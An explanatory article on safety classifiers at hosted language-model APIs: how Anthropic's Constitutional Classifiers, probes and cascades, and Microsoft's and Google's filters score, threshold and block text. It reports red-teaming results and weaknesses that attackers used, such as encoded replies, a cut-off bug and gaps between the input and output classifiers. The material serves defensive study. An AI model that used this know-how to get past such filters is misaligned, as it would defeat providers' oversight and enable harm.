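# Provider-side input and output safety classifiers on hosted language-model APIs

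## What are provider-side safety classifiers, and where do they sit in an API call?

A provider-side safety classifier is a model that scores text for a kind of harm, run by the company that serves a large language model. Most businesses that use language models rent them. Their software sends text over an application programming interface (API) to a provider such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google, and the provider's computers send back an answer. An input classifier reads the request before or while the model answers, and an output classifier reads the answer. Depending on the score, the provider may let the text through, hold it for a further check, cut the answer short, or re-run the request on another, usually less capable, model (called fallback).

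Different providers' classifiers look for different things. Microsoft, which sells models through its cloud, screens for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes the company's classifiers as versions of its Claude models, prompted or specially trained to detect particular breaches of its usage policy. Several can run on one conversation at the same time.

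### The path of a request

Suppose a company sells a study assistant to nursing students, and one of them types, "How much paracetamol does it take to damage an adult's liver?" The student is the end user. The company is the operator. It built the product, wrote the system prompt (standing instructions that the model receives before anything the student types) and decides what appears on the student's screen. The provider trained the model and serves it under its own usage policy. A cloud host, which is a platform that resells or serves models, may sit between the operator and the provider. Examples include Microsoft Foundry, Google Cloud and Amazon Bedrock. One company can fill two of these roles, as Google does when it sells its Gemini models through its own cloud.

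| Where the text is | Who can filter it | Who decides what the filter does |
|---|---|---|
| In the product, before sending | Operator | Operator |
| At the cloud host, in either direction | Cloud host | Cloud host, with some thresholds open to the operator |
| At the provider, before or while the model writes | Provider | Provider, with some categories open to the operator at Google |
| Between an agent and its tools | Cloud host or provider | Depends on the platform |
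| Back in the product, before display | Operator | Operator |

The operator's own check is optional. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* (undated) recommends using the company's free Moderation API or building a filter for the operator's use case.

Microsoft, as a host, runs both the prompt and the completion through classification models that work alongside the language model, according to its *Content filtering overview* (undated). If the filtering system is down or too slow, the request still completes unfiltered, and an error note in the response indicates this. Microsoft also applies default filters to models in its catalogue that customers deploy through a serverless API. The model developer's filters can also apply on a host's platform. In October 2026, Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* listed Amazon Bedrock, Google Cloud and Microsoft Foundry among the platforms where Anthropic's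 refusal handling applies, so a request may pass through filters from two companies.

A provider can block a request before the model generates any text. In undated guidance on its safety checks, OpenAI says it sorts requests to GPT-5 into risk thresholds. If a user may be breaking its policies, OpenAI can hold back the streamed answer while it runs more checks, and no text appears if a check fails.

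Otherwise the model starts to answer, one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes an output classifier built at Anthropic that produces a new score at every token and stops the stream once the score passes a set limit, so the student may see only part of an answer. A classifier that reads only the answer can miss harmful content when a user asks the model to reply in code. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes an exchange classifier that assesses the prompt first, then each stretch of the answer together with the conversation that led to it.

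The software that stops a response after the classifier flags it also matters. Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to attack their system for prize money. During that programme, an implementation error in the cut-off let participants receive up to 128 tokens after the output classifier had flagged the answer as harmful.

If the study assistant is an agent, meaning that the model can call tools such as a drug database, the model also exchanges text with those tools that the student never sees. Microsoft's undated overview of Foundry guardrails lists four places to scan: the user's input, the call to a tool, the tool's response and the final output. Scanning tool calls and responses was still in preview and needs its own controls. In Microsoft's example, an agent has a violence filter on its input and output but no control on its tool calls and responses, so those go unscanned. OpenAI's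 *Path to Astra* (2026), dated 1 September, describes classifiers that also check the Astra model's reasoning and actions for unauthorised behaviour. When these classifiers pause a task in ChatGPT or in Codex, OpenAI's coding product, a person may get to review the action, but over the API the task just stops.

### A refusal, a block and a guardrail

Say the student gets one line back: "Sorry, I can't help with that." She has no way of knowing who stopped her.

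The refusal may have come from the model itself. In a model refusal, the model assesses the question and generates the apology as ordinary text. The operator has some influence over this through the system prompt. For example, stating that the users are nursing students may change the answer.

A safety classifier blocks a response independently of the model's judgement. In October 2026 Google's *Safety and content filters* described its filters as a barrier that does not directly influence the model's behaviour. When a filter blocks a response, it empties the content field and gives the model no feedback. The model may have written a perfectly good paragraph on liver toxicity, but the user sees an apology that the operator's software supplied because the content field was empty.

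The operator's own guardrail may have fired instead, perhaps a list of drug names that somebody added after a complaint. This case is easy to fix because the operator's staff can look up the rule and change it.

The operator's software can often tell these apart where the student cannot, but the labels are inconsistent. In October 2026 Anthropic's documentation gave classifier blocks a "refusal" stop reason, treated model refusals as standard text responses, and reserved error codes for requests that fail input or copyright validation. Four months earlier, Bricken, Murag and Grace (2026), in *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5*, had told Anthropic's customers that blocks and model refusals are both labelled "refusal". The later documentation is probably the better guide, though an operator that depends on the difference would do well to test it. According to UK AISI's *Fallbacks*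 (undated), Inspect, the evaluation software of the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports a Claude classifier block as "content_filter". Microsoft uses the same term for a stop by its own filter.

Some interventions don't stop the response. Anthropic wrote in August 2025 that when a classifier detects a possible attempt to generate spam or malware, the company can add instructions to the system prompt to steer the response. The model then returns ordinary text, and neither the student nor the operator could tell from the wording alone that a classifier was involved.

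### Scores, thresholds and errors

A filter acts when a text's score is at or above a set value, called the threshold. Scores can measure different things, including probability and severity, which are easy to confuse. Probability is the filter's estimate of how likely the text is to belong to a harm category, and severity is how bad the harm would be if it did. Google's *Safety settings* (October 2026) illustrates the difference with two sentences. "The robot punched me" might have the higher probability of being unsafe, while a reader might consider "The robot slashed me up" more severe.

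Probability and severity scores can differ for the same text. Google's sample of a blocked response on its cloud shows a probability score of 0.95 for dangerous content but a severity score of 0.43, which means the content was almost certainly dangerous but only moderately harmful. In October 2026, the direct Gemini API blocked on probability alone, while the API on Google Cloud used both scores by default. Microsoft grades content by severity. Its undated guide to default policies rates a general insult ("You are so stupid") as low and a statement that old people should not be hired as medium, and the default text filter acts on content rated medium or higher. "Medium" therefore refers to probability on the direct Gemini API and to severity on Microsoft's Foundry.

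The direction of the scale can be misleading. Microsoft's guardrails overview labels the Low setting "least restrictive", but also describes it as flagging everything from low severity upwards, which means it catches the most.

Suppose a self-harm filter blocks requests at a probability of 0.70 or higher, and the nursing student's question scores 0.74. The filter blocks a harmless question, which is a false positive. Then someone who intends to take an overdose asks for the same information, presents it as coursework and scores 0.40. The filter lets the request through, which is a false negative. Raising the threshold to 0.80 would let the student's question through, but also harmful requests that score between 0.70 and 0.80. Lowering it to 0.35 would catch the disguised request but block many more students. As long as the scores of harmless and harmful requests overlap, moving the threshold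 reduces one kind of error but increases the other. Filtering by severity instead of probability would not help either, because the possible harm is equally grave in both cases and only the intent differs.

### Why put a filter outside a model that already refuses?

Providers use safety classifiers mainly because training a model to decline harmful requests does not stop all of them. Users find jailbreaks, which are ways of phrasing a request that get around the model's training. On OpenAI's own cyber jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. That still leaves about one attempt in twelve for another safeguard to catch. OpenAI combines trained refusals with system-level classifiers, and also detects and disrupts threats offline.

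Sharma and colleagues borrow the "Swiss-cheese" model from accident research, in which every layer of defense has holes and an attack succeeds only where the holes line up. In their automated tests on chemical-weapons questions, Claude without classifiers refused 14% of jailbreak attempts that were not in the classifiers' training data, while Claude with classifiers refused over 95%. These are the developer's own tests, but a gap that large is hard to attribute to the choice of test. The layers do need to fail on different requests, because classifiers add little if the same trick gets past both them and the model. Partly for this reason, the researchers trained their input classifier to block prompts that set up a code between user and model, because such a code might hide the answer from the output classifier.

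A separate filter is also easier to change. Sharma and colleagues write a list of permitted and forbidden content, generate training examples from it, and train the classifier on those. To address a new threat, the provider can edit the list and retrain the classifier without changing the main model. The provider can also adjust a threshold or pay people to attack the filter without affecting the model's other abilities. Anthropic sets its safeguards for each model and policy category based on the model's capabilities.

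However, a filter that is separate from the model is not always updated separately. In October 2026, Google's configurable filters had no versions of their own. Google does not update the filter for a model it has already released, and may change it only with a later model. Operators might welcome this because the filter stays as it was when they tested it, but it removes part of the case for keeping the filter and model separate.

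### Whose policy the filter applies

This arrangement is a problem for the operator because the filter enforces someone else's policy. The company in the example can tell the model that its users are nursing students. An input classifier may well read that statement too, but the operator can't make the classifier take it into account, except through the settings a platform exposes and the programmes some providers run for verified customers. The operator also can't inspect the classifier to see why the question scored as it did. Google's *Understand and configure safety settings* (October 2026) lists built-in protections against child exploitation, cyberattacks and dangerous weapons that no customer can modify or disable.

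The provider's policy can also protect its own commercial interests. In October 2026, Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* listed a block category for requests that could help develop competing AI models, which the company's commercial terms restrict. Anthropic acknowledges that benign machine-learning work can trigger it. A business that sells a coding assistant to machine-learning engineers is therefore subject to a filter that protects its supplier's market position.

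Providers are fairly open that their safety checks can interrupt legitimate work. Bricken and colleagues wrote in June 2026 that Anthropic had prioritized robustness when tuning the Fable 5 safeguards, so benign technical work would sometimes trigger them. OpenAI warned in September that Astra's checks might stop work with no obvious connection to cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests* (undated) adds that a notice of an extra check does not by itself mean the company has found a violation, and that rewording a request does not guarantee an answer.

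The operator is still responsible for what its users send. Under the GPT-5 checks, OpenAI returns an error and emails a warning to an organisation whose requests repeatedly reach high risk thresholds. If the requests continue past a stated period, usually seven days, OpenAI ends the organisation's access to the model. If the operator sends a stable identifier for each end user, OpenAI can block one person instead of the whole account. The operator may be unable to tell a blocked user much about the reason, however. Anthropic normally gives a policy area for each block, but it leaves the category field permanently empty when a block fits none of the named areas.

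## How does a safety classifier reach its decision?

Anthropic has published enough about its classifiers to show how they score text and how a score leads to a block. Its researchers described Constitutional Classifiers in January 2025 and a successor that needs much less compute, Constitutional Classifiers++, in January 2026. Both target requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons.

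### From a written list to a trained classifier

Sharma and colleagues begin with two lists in plain English, together called a constitution. In the chemical-weapons version, one list covers restricted content, such as acquiring or producing certain toxic chemicals. The other covers permitted content, such as household chemicals, common medications and school laboratory work. The permitted list also includes creating a fake ID, running a Ponzi scheme and hacking into hospitals. Anthropic does not want Claude to help with those either, but this classifier is meant to detect only chemical-weapons content, so the researchers label every other kind of wrongdoing as harmless.

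The researchers turn the lists into labelled training examples by prompting a "helpful-only" model, which was not trained to decline harmful requests, to write questions across all the categories and then both harmful and harmless answers. Another model removes any refusals, since these would make the labels less reliable. The researchers then vary the examples by translating them, paraphrasing them, changing the system prompt and rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks. They also add ordinary harmless text collected from contractors rather than from customers' conversations.

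Adding harmless examples generated from the permitted list made the classifiers over 40% more robust against attacks. These examples improved robustness because the researchers compared classifiers at a fixed false-positive rate. A classifier that can't distinguish school chemistry from weapons chemistry needs a very high threshold to avoid blocking harmless questions, and a high threshold lets more attacks through.

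*HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a technical report from the company Astroware AI, takes this idea further. It describes a request classifier whose constitution has 46 policies and 2,940 subcategories. For every harmful subcategory, the company generates a harmless counterpart that keeps the topic and vocabulary but changes the intent. The nursing student's question about paracetamol and the same question from someone planning an overdose would make such a pair. The pairs are meant to stop the classifier from learning that certain words are dangerous in themselves.

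Sharma and colleagues then fine-tuned a language model on the examples, meaning they continued its training on this one task. They got the best results from a base model, which has been trained to predict text but not to behave like an assistant. A model with the usual safety training may already treat all talk of explosives as harmful, for instance, which interferes with a narrower definition.

### Scoring the request

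The input classifier labels a conversation by predicting the next word. Software inserts the whole conversation into a template that contains a description of the task, a question about whether any of the conversation could help someone cause widespread harm with chemicals, and, at the end, the unfinished sentence "The dialog was". The classifier completes the sentence with "harmful" or "not harmful", and the relative probability of the two completions can serve as the score.

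The published template instructs the classifier to interpret the conversation in the context of the system prompt, and to check the system prompt itself for harmful content. In this design, the score therefore takes into account the operator's statement that its users are nursing students. The template also instructs the classifier to flag any conversation that is completely unintelligible. Software that sends long encoded strings for innocent reasons could plausibly be flagged under that rule. The template dates from January 2025, and Anthropic may well have changed it since.

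### Scoring an answer as it streams

The output classifier has a harder task because it must decide before the answer is complete. Each training answer carries a single label, *y*, which is 1 if the whole text is harmful and 0 if it isn't. After every token, the classifier estimates the probability that the complete answer will turn out harmful. Training then penalises the gap between each estimate and the label:

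L = λ · L(next token) + Σₜ L(y, pₜ)

Here pₜ is the estimate after *t* tokens, and L(y, pₜ) is the binary cross-entropy, a standard penalty that grows as the estimate moves away from the label. If the answer is harmful, an estimate of 0.9 gives a penalty of about 0.1, and an estimate of 0.1 gives about 2.3. λ sets the weight of the other term, which keeps the classifier good at predicting text while it learns the new task.

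Once a high score has ended the answer, later low scores can't restore it. If the threshold is 0.60 and an answer about liver damage scores 0.10, 0.62 and 0.20 on three successive tokens, the answer stops at the second token even though the third score is below the threshold. To prepare the classifier for this, Sharma and colleagues gradually replace the current score in training with the highest score so far. If the answer in the example were harmless, training would keep penalising the 0.62 at every later token. They don't train this way from the start because only the highest-scoring token would receive any correction, which can make training unstable.

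Streaming reduces accuracy somewhat. The researchers found that the next-word method also worked better for judging answers, but they gave the output classifier a small extra layer that produces a number at each token because that made streaming simpler to build.

They also checked whether the classifiers stop an answer soon enough. The system blocked 96.7% of 10,000 outputs from jailbreak attempts when it assessed each output whole. The researchers then took each answer that the output classifier had blocked, cut it off at the token where the stream would have stopped, and had another model assess the part a user would have seen. That model rated 117 of these partial answers harmful, or 1.17% of all attempts, so the classifier usually stopped a blocked answer in time.

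### Choosing the thresholds

With two classifiers there are two thresholds to set, and either classifier can block a conversation. For the updated version of their system, Sharma and colleagues tried many combinations and kept the one that caught the most jailbreaks while staying under three caps on false positives:

- On longer conversations from WildChat, a public collection of real ChatGPT logs, the false-positive rate could rise by at most 0.5 percentage points over the unguarded model.
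- On single-question conversations from WildChat, it could be at most 5%.
- On OR-Bench, a benchmark for refusals of harmless requests, it could rise by at most 5 percentage points.

If one pair of thresholds catches 97% of jailbreaks but adds 0.8 points of false positives on the longer WildChat conversations, and another catches 95% and adds 0.4, the procedure discards the pair that catches 97% because it exceeds the first cap. How much inconvenience to accept is a business decision, and the researchers make it before they look for the thresholds that give the best protection within that limit.

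The choice of harmless text matters as much as the caps. Most WildChat conversations have nothing to do with chemistry, so a classifier can meet all the caps and still wrongly flag many harmless chemistry questions. The updated classifiers wrongly flagged 1.5% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a general knowledge test, but 26% of those in GPQA, a set of very difficult science questions. On 1,000 chemistry conversations from WildChat, the model itself declined 3.6% and the classifiers blocked another 3.4%. Larger classifiers made fewer of these mistakes on the two sets of test questions, which suggests that the mistakes are partly due to small classifiers' weaker understanding of advanced chemistry.

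### Testing the prototype

The researchers built the prototype before this balancing work and tuned it above all for robustness. It used classifiers fine-tuned from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to guard the same model against the whole range of CBRN questions. The researchers invited 405 people to try to break this prototype, a kind of test known as red-teaming, and about 183 took an active part. Each had the same ten forbidden questions and could earn up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single approach that gets detailed answers to nearly every question in a field.

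An answer counted as a success if it contained at least half the detail that an unguarded model would give. None of the 113 reports succeeded on all ten questions, though nine succeeded on more than six. When the researchers required the full detail of an unguarded model, no report succeeded on more than five questions, and no participant succeeded on more than six across all their reports.

The often-quoted figure of "over 3,000 hours" is the low end of an estimate by Sharma and colleagues. They put the most likely effort at 4,720 hours, with a 90% confidence interval from 3,242 to 7,417. They calibrated the estimate on participants' self-reported hours, which may be too high.

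The main weakness of the result is that the prototype refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's own chat service. A filter that refuses this much will stop many attacks, so the test shows that such a defence is possible but not that it is commercially viable. However, the attackers may have obtained less useful information than their scores imply, because the researchers say the highest-scoring reports mainly exploited flaws in the grading scheme.

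Universal jailbreaks matter most to the researchers because a dangerous project takes many steps, and failure at any of them can end it. In their simple model, someone with fully detailed help completes each step 95% of the time, and someone with half the detail completes it 50% of the time. They assume that an attacker as good as their best participant gets full detail on 60% of the steps against the classifiers and half the detail on the rest, which gives a success rate per step of 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.77. Over 50 steps, the chance of finishing is 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8%, without the classifiers and 0.77⁵⁰, or about 0.0002%, with them. The classifiers therefore reduce the chance by a factor of roughly 36,000, and the paper's own simulation gives a median of about 100,000. The precise number means little, as the researchers accept, because real steps depend on one another and a person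 who fails at one can ask again. But the model shows why a filter that only degrades the answers could still be worth having.

They also measured what each part contributed, using a sample of the prompts from the programme. An unguarded model gave a sufficiently detailed answer to about 16% of them, and a model with ordinary safety training to about 14%. Adding the input classifier produced most of the reduction, bringing the rate down to 2%, and adding the output classifier brought it to 0.5%.

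### The updated version

The updated version used a much longer list of permitted content, more training data and recalibrated thresholds. Its classifiers were based on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a smaller and cheaper model, and covered only chemical weapons. In automated tests, 4.4% of jailbreak attempts succeeded against this version, according to Anthropic's announcement of *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025).

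The researchers then ran it on 5,000 conversations sampled from free and paying users of Claude.ai, where it raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. Anthropic says the increase was not statistically significant. The narrower subject probably also helped keep refusals low. When Sharma and colleagues applied their improved methods to the prototype's wider CBRN constitution, the classifiers wrongly refused about 1.74% of traffic. That is far below 44%, but more than four times the usually quoted 0.38.

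Running the classifiers increased computing costs by 23.7%. The researchers estimated this from typical traffic, in which a conversation had about 19,000 input tokens and 600 output tokens. An increase of that size is a serious drawback for a company that serves millions of conversations, and later work mainly aimed to reduce it.

The paper tested the updated version with automated attacks only, but Anthropic opened a public demonstration on chemical weapons in February 2025. Over a week, 339 people spent an estimated 3,700 hours trying to get detailed answers to eight questions. After five days, four participants passed all eight. Anthropic judged one of their methods to be a universal jailbreak and another to be borderline. According to the announcement, the universal jailbreak came from this demonstration, and participants in the prototype's bug bounty programme found none. A later Anthropic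 post, *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, attributes the universal jailbreak to a "bug bounty program", which could suggest that the prototype had failed.

Anthropic argues that the demonstration was easier for attackers than real conditions would be. Participants learned at once from an automatic grader whether an answer was good enough, and the company left the classifiers unchanged all week when it could have repaired them. Both points are fair, but participants still defeated within a week a system that had looked very strong in automated tests, which is a good reason not to judge a filter by those tests alone.

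Anthropic has not released its classifiers, so *HaloGuard 1.0* is useful as a rough check on the method. The smaller of its two models, with 0.8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), had a false-positive rate of 4.3% and a false-negative rate of 9.5% across seven public benchmarks. The larger model had a false-positive rate of 3.5%. These are also a developer's own results, and they aren't comparable with the 0.38 points from Claude.ai because benchmarks contain far more borderline requests than ordinary traffic does. The results suggest that another company can build a working classifier from a written constitution.

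### Reading the question and the answer together

Further attacks on the 2025 design exploited the fact that one classifier checked only the request and the other checked only the answer. Cunningham and colleagues fixed this by replacing the pair with a single exchange classifier. Their existing input classifier worked well in the new role, so they used it unchanged.

They compared the designs by counting "high-risk vulnerabilities", which they define as attacks that get more than five of eight forbidden questions answered in at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. Attackers found 13 of these in 695,000 queries against the older input-output pair and 2 in 226,000 queries against the exchange classifier, which is less than half the rate per query. Four of the attacks on the input-output pair worked on all eight questions and took an average of 27 hours, by the attackers' own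 account. The only attack that did so against the exchange classifier took 100 hours.

These numbers are small, however. If the two designs were equally robust and each vulnerability were an independent event, chance alone would produce a result at least this favourable to the exchange classifier about one time in four. The improvement is probably real, because the longer search times also favour the exchange classifier and there is a clear reason to expect a classifier with more context to do better, but its size is much less certain. The exchange classifier also cost 50% more to run than the pair it replaced.

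### A cheap stage before a costly one

Nearly all traffic is harmless, so running a compute-intensive classifier on every conversation wastes most of that compute. A cascade instead runs a lighter classifier on everything and passes anything suspicious to the heavier one, which decides whether to block it.

Suppose the first stage costs 1% as much to run as the main model, and the second stage costs 50% as much. If the first stage reads all traffic and flags 5% of it for the second stage, the total cost is 1% + (5% × 50%) = 3.5% of the main model's cost, compared with 50% for running the second stage on everything.

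The two stages need different thresholds. A first-stage flag has no effect on the user except perhaps a short delay, so the provider can set that threshold low and accept many false alarms. Cunningham and colleagues set the first-stage threshold in their first cascade to catch the vast majority of the attacks in their internal collections. They set the second-stage threshold so that, on its own, the second stage would flag 0.1% of WildChat conversations. The second stage can't catch an attack that the first stage misses, so the first threshold affects security as well as computing costs.

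This cascade cost 5.4 times less than the single exchange classifier, but part of that saving came from the researchers' move to a newer, more efficient second-stage classifier, which alone cut the cost threefold. Attackers found five high-risk vulnerabilities in 569,000 queries, almost exactly the same rate as for the exchange classifier. No attack in the paid programme got the model to answer all the questions in full detail. Expert attackers outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks, using automated tools and a lot of effort.

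Cunningham and colleagues note that OpenAI uses a similar arrangement. Its first tier is a fast classifier that checks whether the content relates to biology, whereas Anthropic's first stage checks for signs of an attack.

In Anthropic's first cascade, the first stage was a language model about a third of the size of the second. It read all traffic, while the second stage read only about 10%, so the first stage accounted for about 77% of the total compute. To save much more, the researchers needed a first stage that used almost no compute.

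### Linear probes

They found it inside the main model. As a language model processes each token, its layers produce long lists of numbers, called activations, which it uses to work out the next token. A linear probe is a very small classifier that takes these numbers, multiplies each by a learned weight, adds up the results and turns the total into a probability. Cunningham and colleagues write it as:

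p(harmful, given tokens 1 to t) = σ(Wᵀψₜ + b)

In this formula, ψₜ is the list of activations at token *t*, W is the list of weights and b is a constant. The sum inside the brackets, called the logit, can be any number. The function σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ) converts it to a probability between 0 and 1. For example, a logit of 0 becomes 0.5, 2 becomes 0.88 and −3 becomes 0.05.

The main model computes the activations anyway, so the probe adds only the multiplication and the sum. In an example from Cunningham and colleagues using Google's open Gemma 3 models, a probe on all the layers of the 27-billion-parameter version needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier the size of the 4-billion-parameter version needs about 8 billion, over 20,000 times as many.

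With the simple formula, one odd token in a live stream can cause a spike and stop a harmless answer. The researchers therefore average the logit over 16 tokens during training and use a similar running average in live operation.

The other problem is that harmful and harmless conversations can begin in the same way. Two conversations might both open with ten minutes of questions about hospital pharmacy stock, after which one turns into a request for a weapon and the other stays harmless. Because their labels differ, ordinary training pushes the probe towards a score of 0.5 throughout the innocent opening. The researchers fix this by weighting the penalty at each token by e raised to the power of its averaged logit, so a token with a logit of 2 counts about 150 times as much as one with a logit of −3. The probe then receives almost no penalty for giving the opening a low score, but a heavy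 one for a confident false alarm in a harmless conversation.

On about 7,000 recorded exchanges from earlier red-teaming, the best probe let through fewer attacks than the small first-stage classifier and nearly matched the one fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5. However, it flagged harmless scientific requests more often. Anthropic claims that attackers find a model's internal activations much harder to manipulate than its output. This is plausible, but the test can't establish it, because nobody could adapt the recorded attacks to the probe.

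Only whoever runs the main model can use a probe, since nobody else can see the activations. Each probe is also tied to one model. The probe for Claude Sonnet 4.5 uses that model's activations, and a new model would presumably need a new probe, so probes lack some of the independence that makes a separate filter attractive.

### The combined system

Constitutional Classifiers++ puts these parts together. The probe watches every conversation. If its score passes a threshold, an exchange classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5 reads the conversation too, and the system combines the two logits:

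z(final) = 0.55 · z(probe) + 0.45 · z(classifier)

Suppose the probe gives the nursing student's question a logit of 2, or a probability of 0.88, and the exchange classifier gives it −3. The combined logit is 1.10 − 1.35 = −0.25, or a probability of 0.44. The question might then go through, even though the probe alone gave it a high probability of being harmful. The combination helps because the probe and the separate classifier tend to make different mistakes. Two separate classifiers agree more often, so combining them helps less.

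Cunningham and colleagues compare the four designs as follows. They report compute relative to their own version of the 2025 input-output pair, not the main model.

| Design | Relative cost | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Share of live traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input and output classifiers | 100% | 13 in 695,000 queries | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 in 226,000 queries | 0.038% |
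| Two-stage cascade | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 queries | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and exchange classifier | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 queries | 0.050% |

The paper's "40-fold" reduction in compute is relative to the exchange classifier, which uses the most compute of the four. The reduction is about 29-fold relative to the older pair. The 3.5% in the table measures something different from the 3.5% total in the earlier illustration. Anthropic puts the added compute at roughly 1% of the main model's on Claude Opus 4 traffic.

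Attackers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the combined system. They found one high-risk vulnerability, after 30 hours, and no attack that got answers to all eight questions with even half the detail of an unguarded model's answers. This vulnerability rate is the lowest in the table, but it rests on a single event and the smallest number of queries. Chance would produce a gap this large between the combined system and the input-output pair about one time in seven. The rewards, some of the questions and the guarded models also changed between rounds. The evidence supports the claim that the new system uses far less compute without being noticeably weaker, but more testing is needed to establish whether it is stronger.

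The 0.05% refusal rate comes from a "shadow" deployment on Claude Sonnet 4.5 between 1 December 2025 and 1 January 2026, in which the classifier ran on live traffic to test what it would have blocked, without blocking anything. The probe passed about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, so out of a million requests, about 55,000 would reach that stage and about 500 would be refused.

Anthropic describes the 0.05% figure as a refusal rate on harmless queries and as an 87% drop from the original system. The paper defines it as the share of all queries refused, and some of those refusals may have been correct, so 0.05% is better understood as an upper limit on false positives. The 87% drop is relative to the 0.38 percentage points reported in early 2025, which came from a different sample, model and constitution. In the researchers' comparison, the input-output pair refused 0.073% of live traffic,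 so the drop is closer to a third. The two designs in between refused less than the final system does. The move to probes has done little to reduce refusals for operators, and the savings have gone mainly to Anthropic.

### Microsoft's severity classifiers

Anthropic's weapons classifiers make a yes-or-no decision, while Microsoft's main filters grade severity. In June 2026 Microsoft described its filters as an "ensemble of multi-class classification models" that rates text in each of four harm categories as safe, low, medium or high. A multi-class classifier chooses among more than two labels. It might, for example, give a text a 10% chance of being safe, 25% of being low, 60% of being medium and 5% of being high, and report "medium". One text can receive labels in several categories.

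In a guide to its Azure AI Content Safety service, last updated in November 2025, Microsoft says that its text model rates severity on a scale from 0 to 7 and can merge neighbouring pairs into the four levels. In November 2025, Microsoft also used optional yes-or-no classifiers to detect attempts to jailbreak the model and to match known copyrighted text or code.

Operators can read what a grade means and dispute how it was applied. Microsoft publishes a definition and an example sentence for every level, and in June 2026 its guide listed self-harm terms in a medical context as safe but requests for advice on how to self-harm as medium. The nursing student's question could fall under either, depending on how much context the classifier has. However, grades allow only coarse adjustments. With a probability score, a provider can move a threshold from 0.70 to 0.72, whereas an operator that moves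 a Microsoft filter from medium to high lets through everything graded medium, from her question to open encouragement of self-harm.

The same guide describes the classifiers only as neural models and gives no error rates to compare with Anthropic's figures on attacks and refusals. The two companies make similar statements about training data. In April 2026, Microsoft said that it does not train its filters on customers' prompts or completions without their consent.

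Microsoft says it trained and tested its text models for the four harm categories in English, German, Japanese, Spanish, French, Italian, Portuguese and Chinese. The models can work in many other languages, but Microsoft warns that accuracy and false-positive rates may vary and advises customers to test thoroughly. A company that sells a study assistant to nursing students in Poland, for example, would have to measure for itself how often the filter misclassifies their questions.

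## Which filter settings can an operator change?

Microsoft Foundry, Google's Gemini models and Amazon Bedrock let operators adjust how strictly filters treat hate speech, sexual material, violence and similar content. By default, Microsoft blocks content of medium severity, Google leaves its adjustable filters off for recent models, and Amazon applies none until someone creates one. OpenAI's and Anthropic's published guidance on blocked requests describes no threshold that ordinary operators can change.

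A company that sells a writing assistant to crime novelists would probably want the loosest filter setting available, because its users routinely write about murder. How far it can loosen the filters depends mainly on where it buys the model.

### Microsoft Foundry

Microsoft's adjustable filters cover hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm. In June 2026 Microsoft applied a medium threshold to all four by default, for prompts and completions alike, in the OpenAI text models it hosts. Text that the classifier grades "safe" always passes, whatever the setting. In December 2025 Microsoft let every customer choose among three thresholds for each category:

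- Low blocks text of low, medium or high severity.
- Medium blocks text of medium or high severity.
- High blocks only text of high severity.

The operator sets severity thresholds separately for prompts and completions. For example, a writing assistant for novelists could accept prompts below high severity while keeping the medium threshold for completions. This would suit a company that worries more about what its product writes than about what its customers write.

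Low is the strictest setting on this scale, although Microsoft's guardrails overview labels it "least restrictive". In June 2026 Microsoft also advised operators to start with restrictive settings by choosing "higher severity thresholds" and then adjusting downward. An operator who follows this literally starts with the loosest filter and tightens it.

This confusion may have affected at least one customer. In *Azure AI Foundry Agent*, a question on Microsoft's support forum, JDA (2026) described a forensic engineering firm whose agent searches the firm's own case files. The violence filter kept blocking answers about forklift accidents, even though the firm had set every category to "LOW". A forum moderator on Microsoft's external staff replied that this was expected, and suggested seeking approval for modified filtering or rewriting the case descriptions in more abstract language. The moderator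 did not suggest the High threshold, which any customer can choose and which allows all content of low or medium severity. The post doesn't make clear what "LOW" meant, but if it meant the Low threshold, the firm had chosen the strictest setting available.

#### What needs Microsoft's approval

An operator needs approval to turn the harm filters partly or fully off. In December 2025, an operator also needed approval for "annotate only", a setting in which the classifiers return their grades with the response but block nothing. Without approval, an operator can only override the four harm controls on user inputs and outputs with a different threshold, not delete them.

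Few small companies are likely to qualify. In June 2026, Microsoft accepted applications only from customers and partners that were managed by a Microsoft account team or belonged to an eligible programme. In its documentation six months earlier, Microsoft mentioned only managed customers and said that nobody could become one at that time. The company with the writing assistant should therefore plan on High as its loosest setting.

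#### Where a setting applies

Microsoft calls a named set of filter controls a guardrail. Operators can't edit the default guardrail, but they can create their own and assign it to a deployment, which is a running copy of a model. They can also override the deployment's guardrail for a single request by naming a different one in the request's header. For example, the writing assistant could apply a strict guardrail to its children's titles and a loose one to its thrillers. The override doesn't work for chats that include images, where the default guardrail applies.

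As of June 2026, according to Microsoft, an agent's guardrail fully replaced that of its underlying model, and an agent without one inherited the model's. An operator that loosened the model's guardrail would therefore see no change in an agent that had its own, stricter one. Operators also could not set an agent's guardrail to annotate content without blocking it.

On the input side, the four harm filters in Microsoft's chat API check only the latest user message. If a novelist pasted in a violent chapter three messages ago, the filters don't check it again. They don't check the system prompt either, so saying there that all users are novelists probably has no effect on the grade. By contrast, the classifier template that Anthropic's researchers published in 2025 takes the system prompt into account. Microsoft advises operators who get unexpected grades to check whether missing context,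 such as the fact that a text is fictional, would change the interpretation. An operator's software could add "This is a scene from a crime novel" to each user message, but the operator would have to test whether that helps.

#### Optional detectors and blocklists

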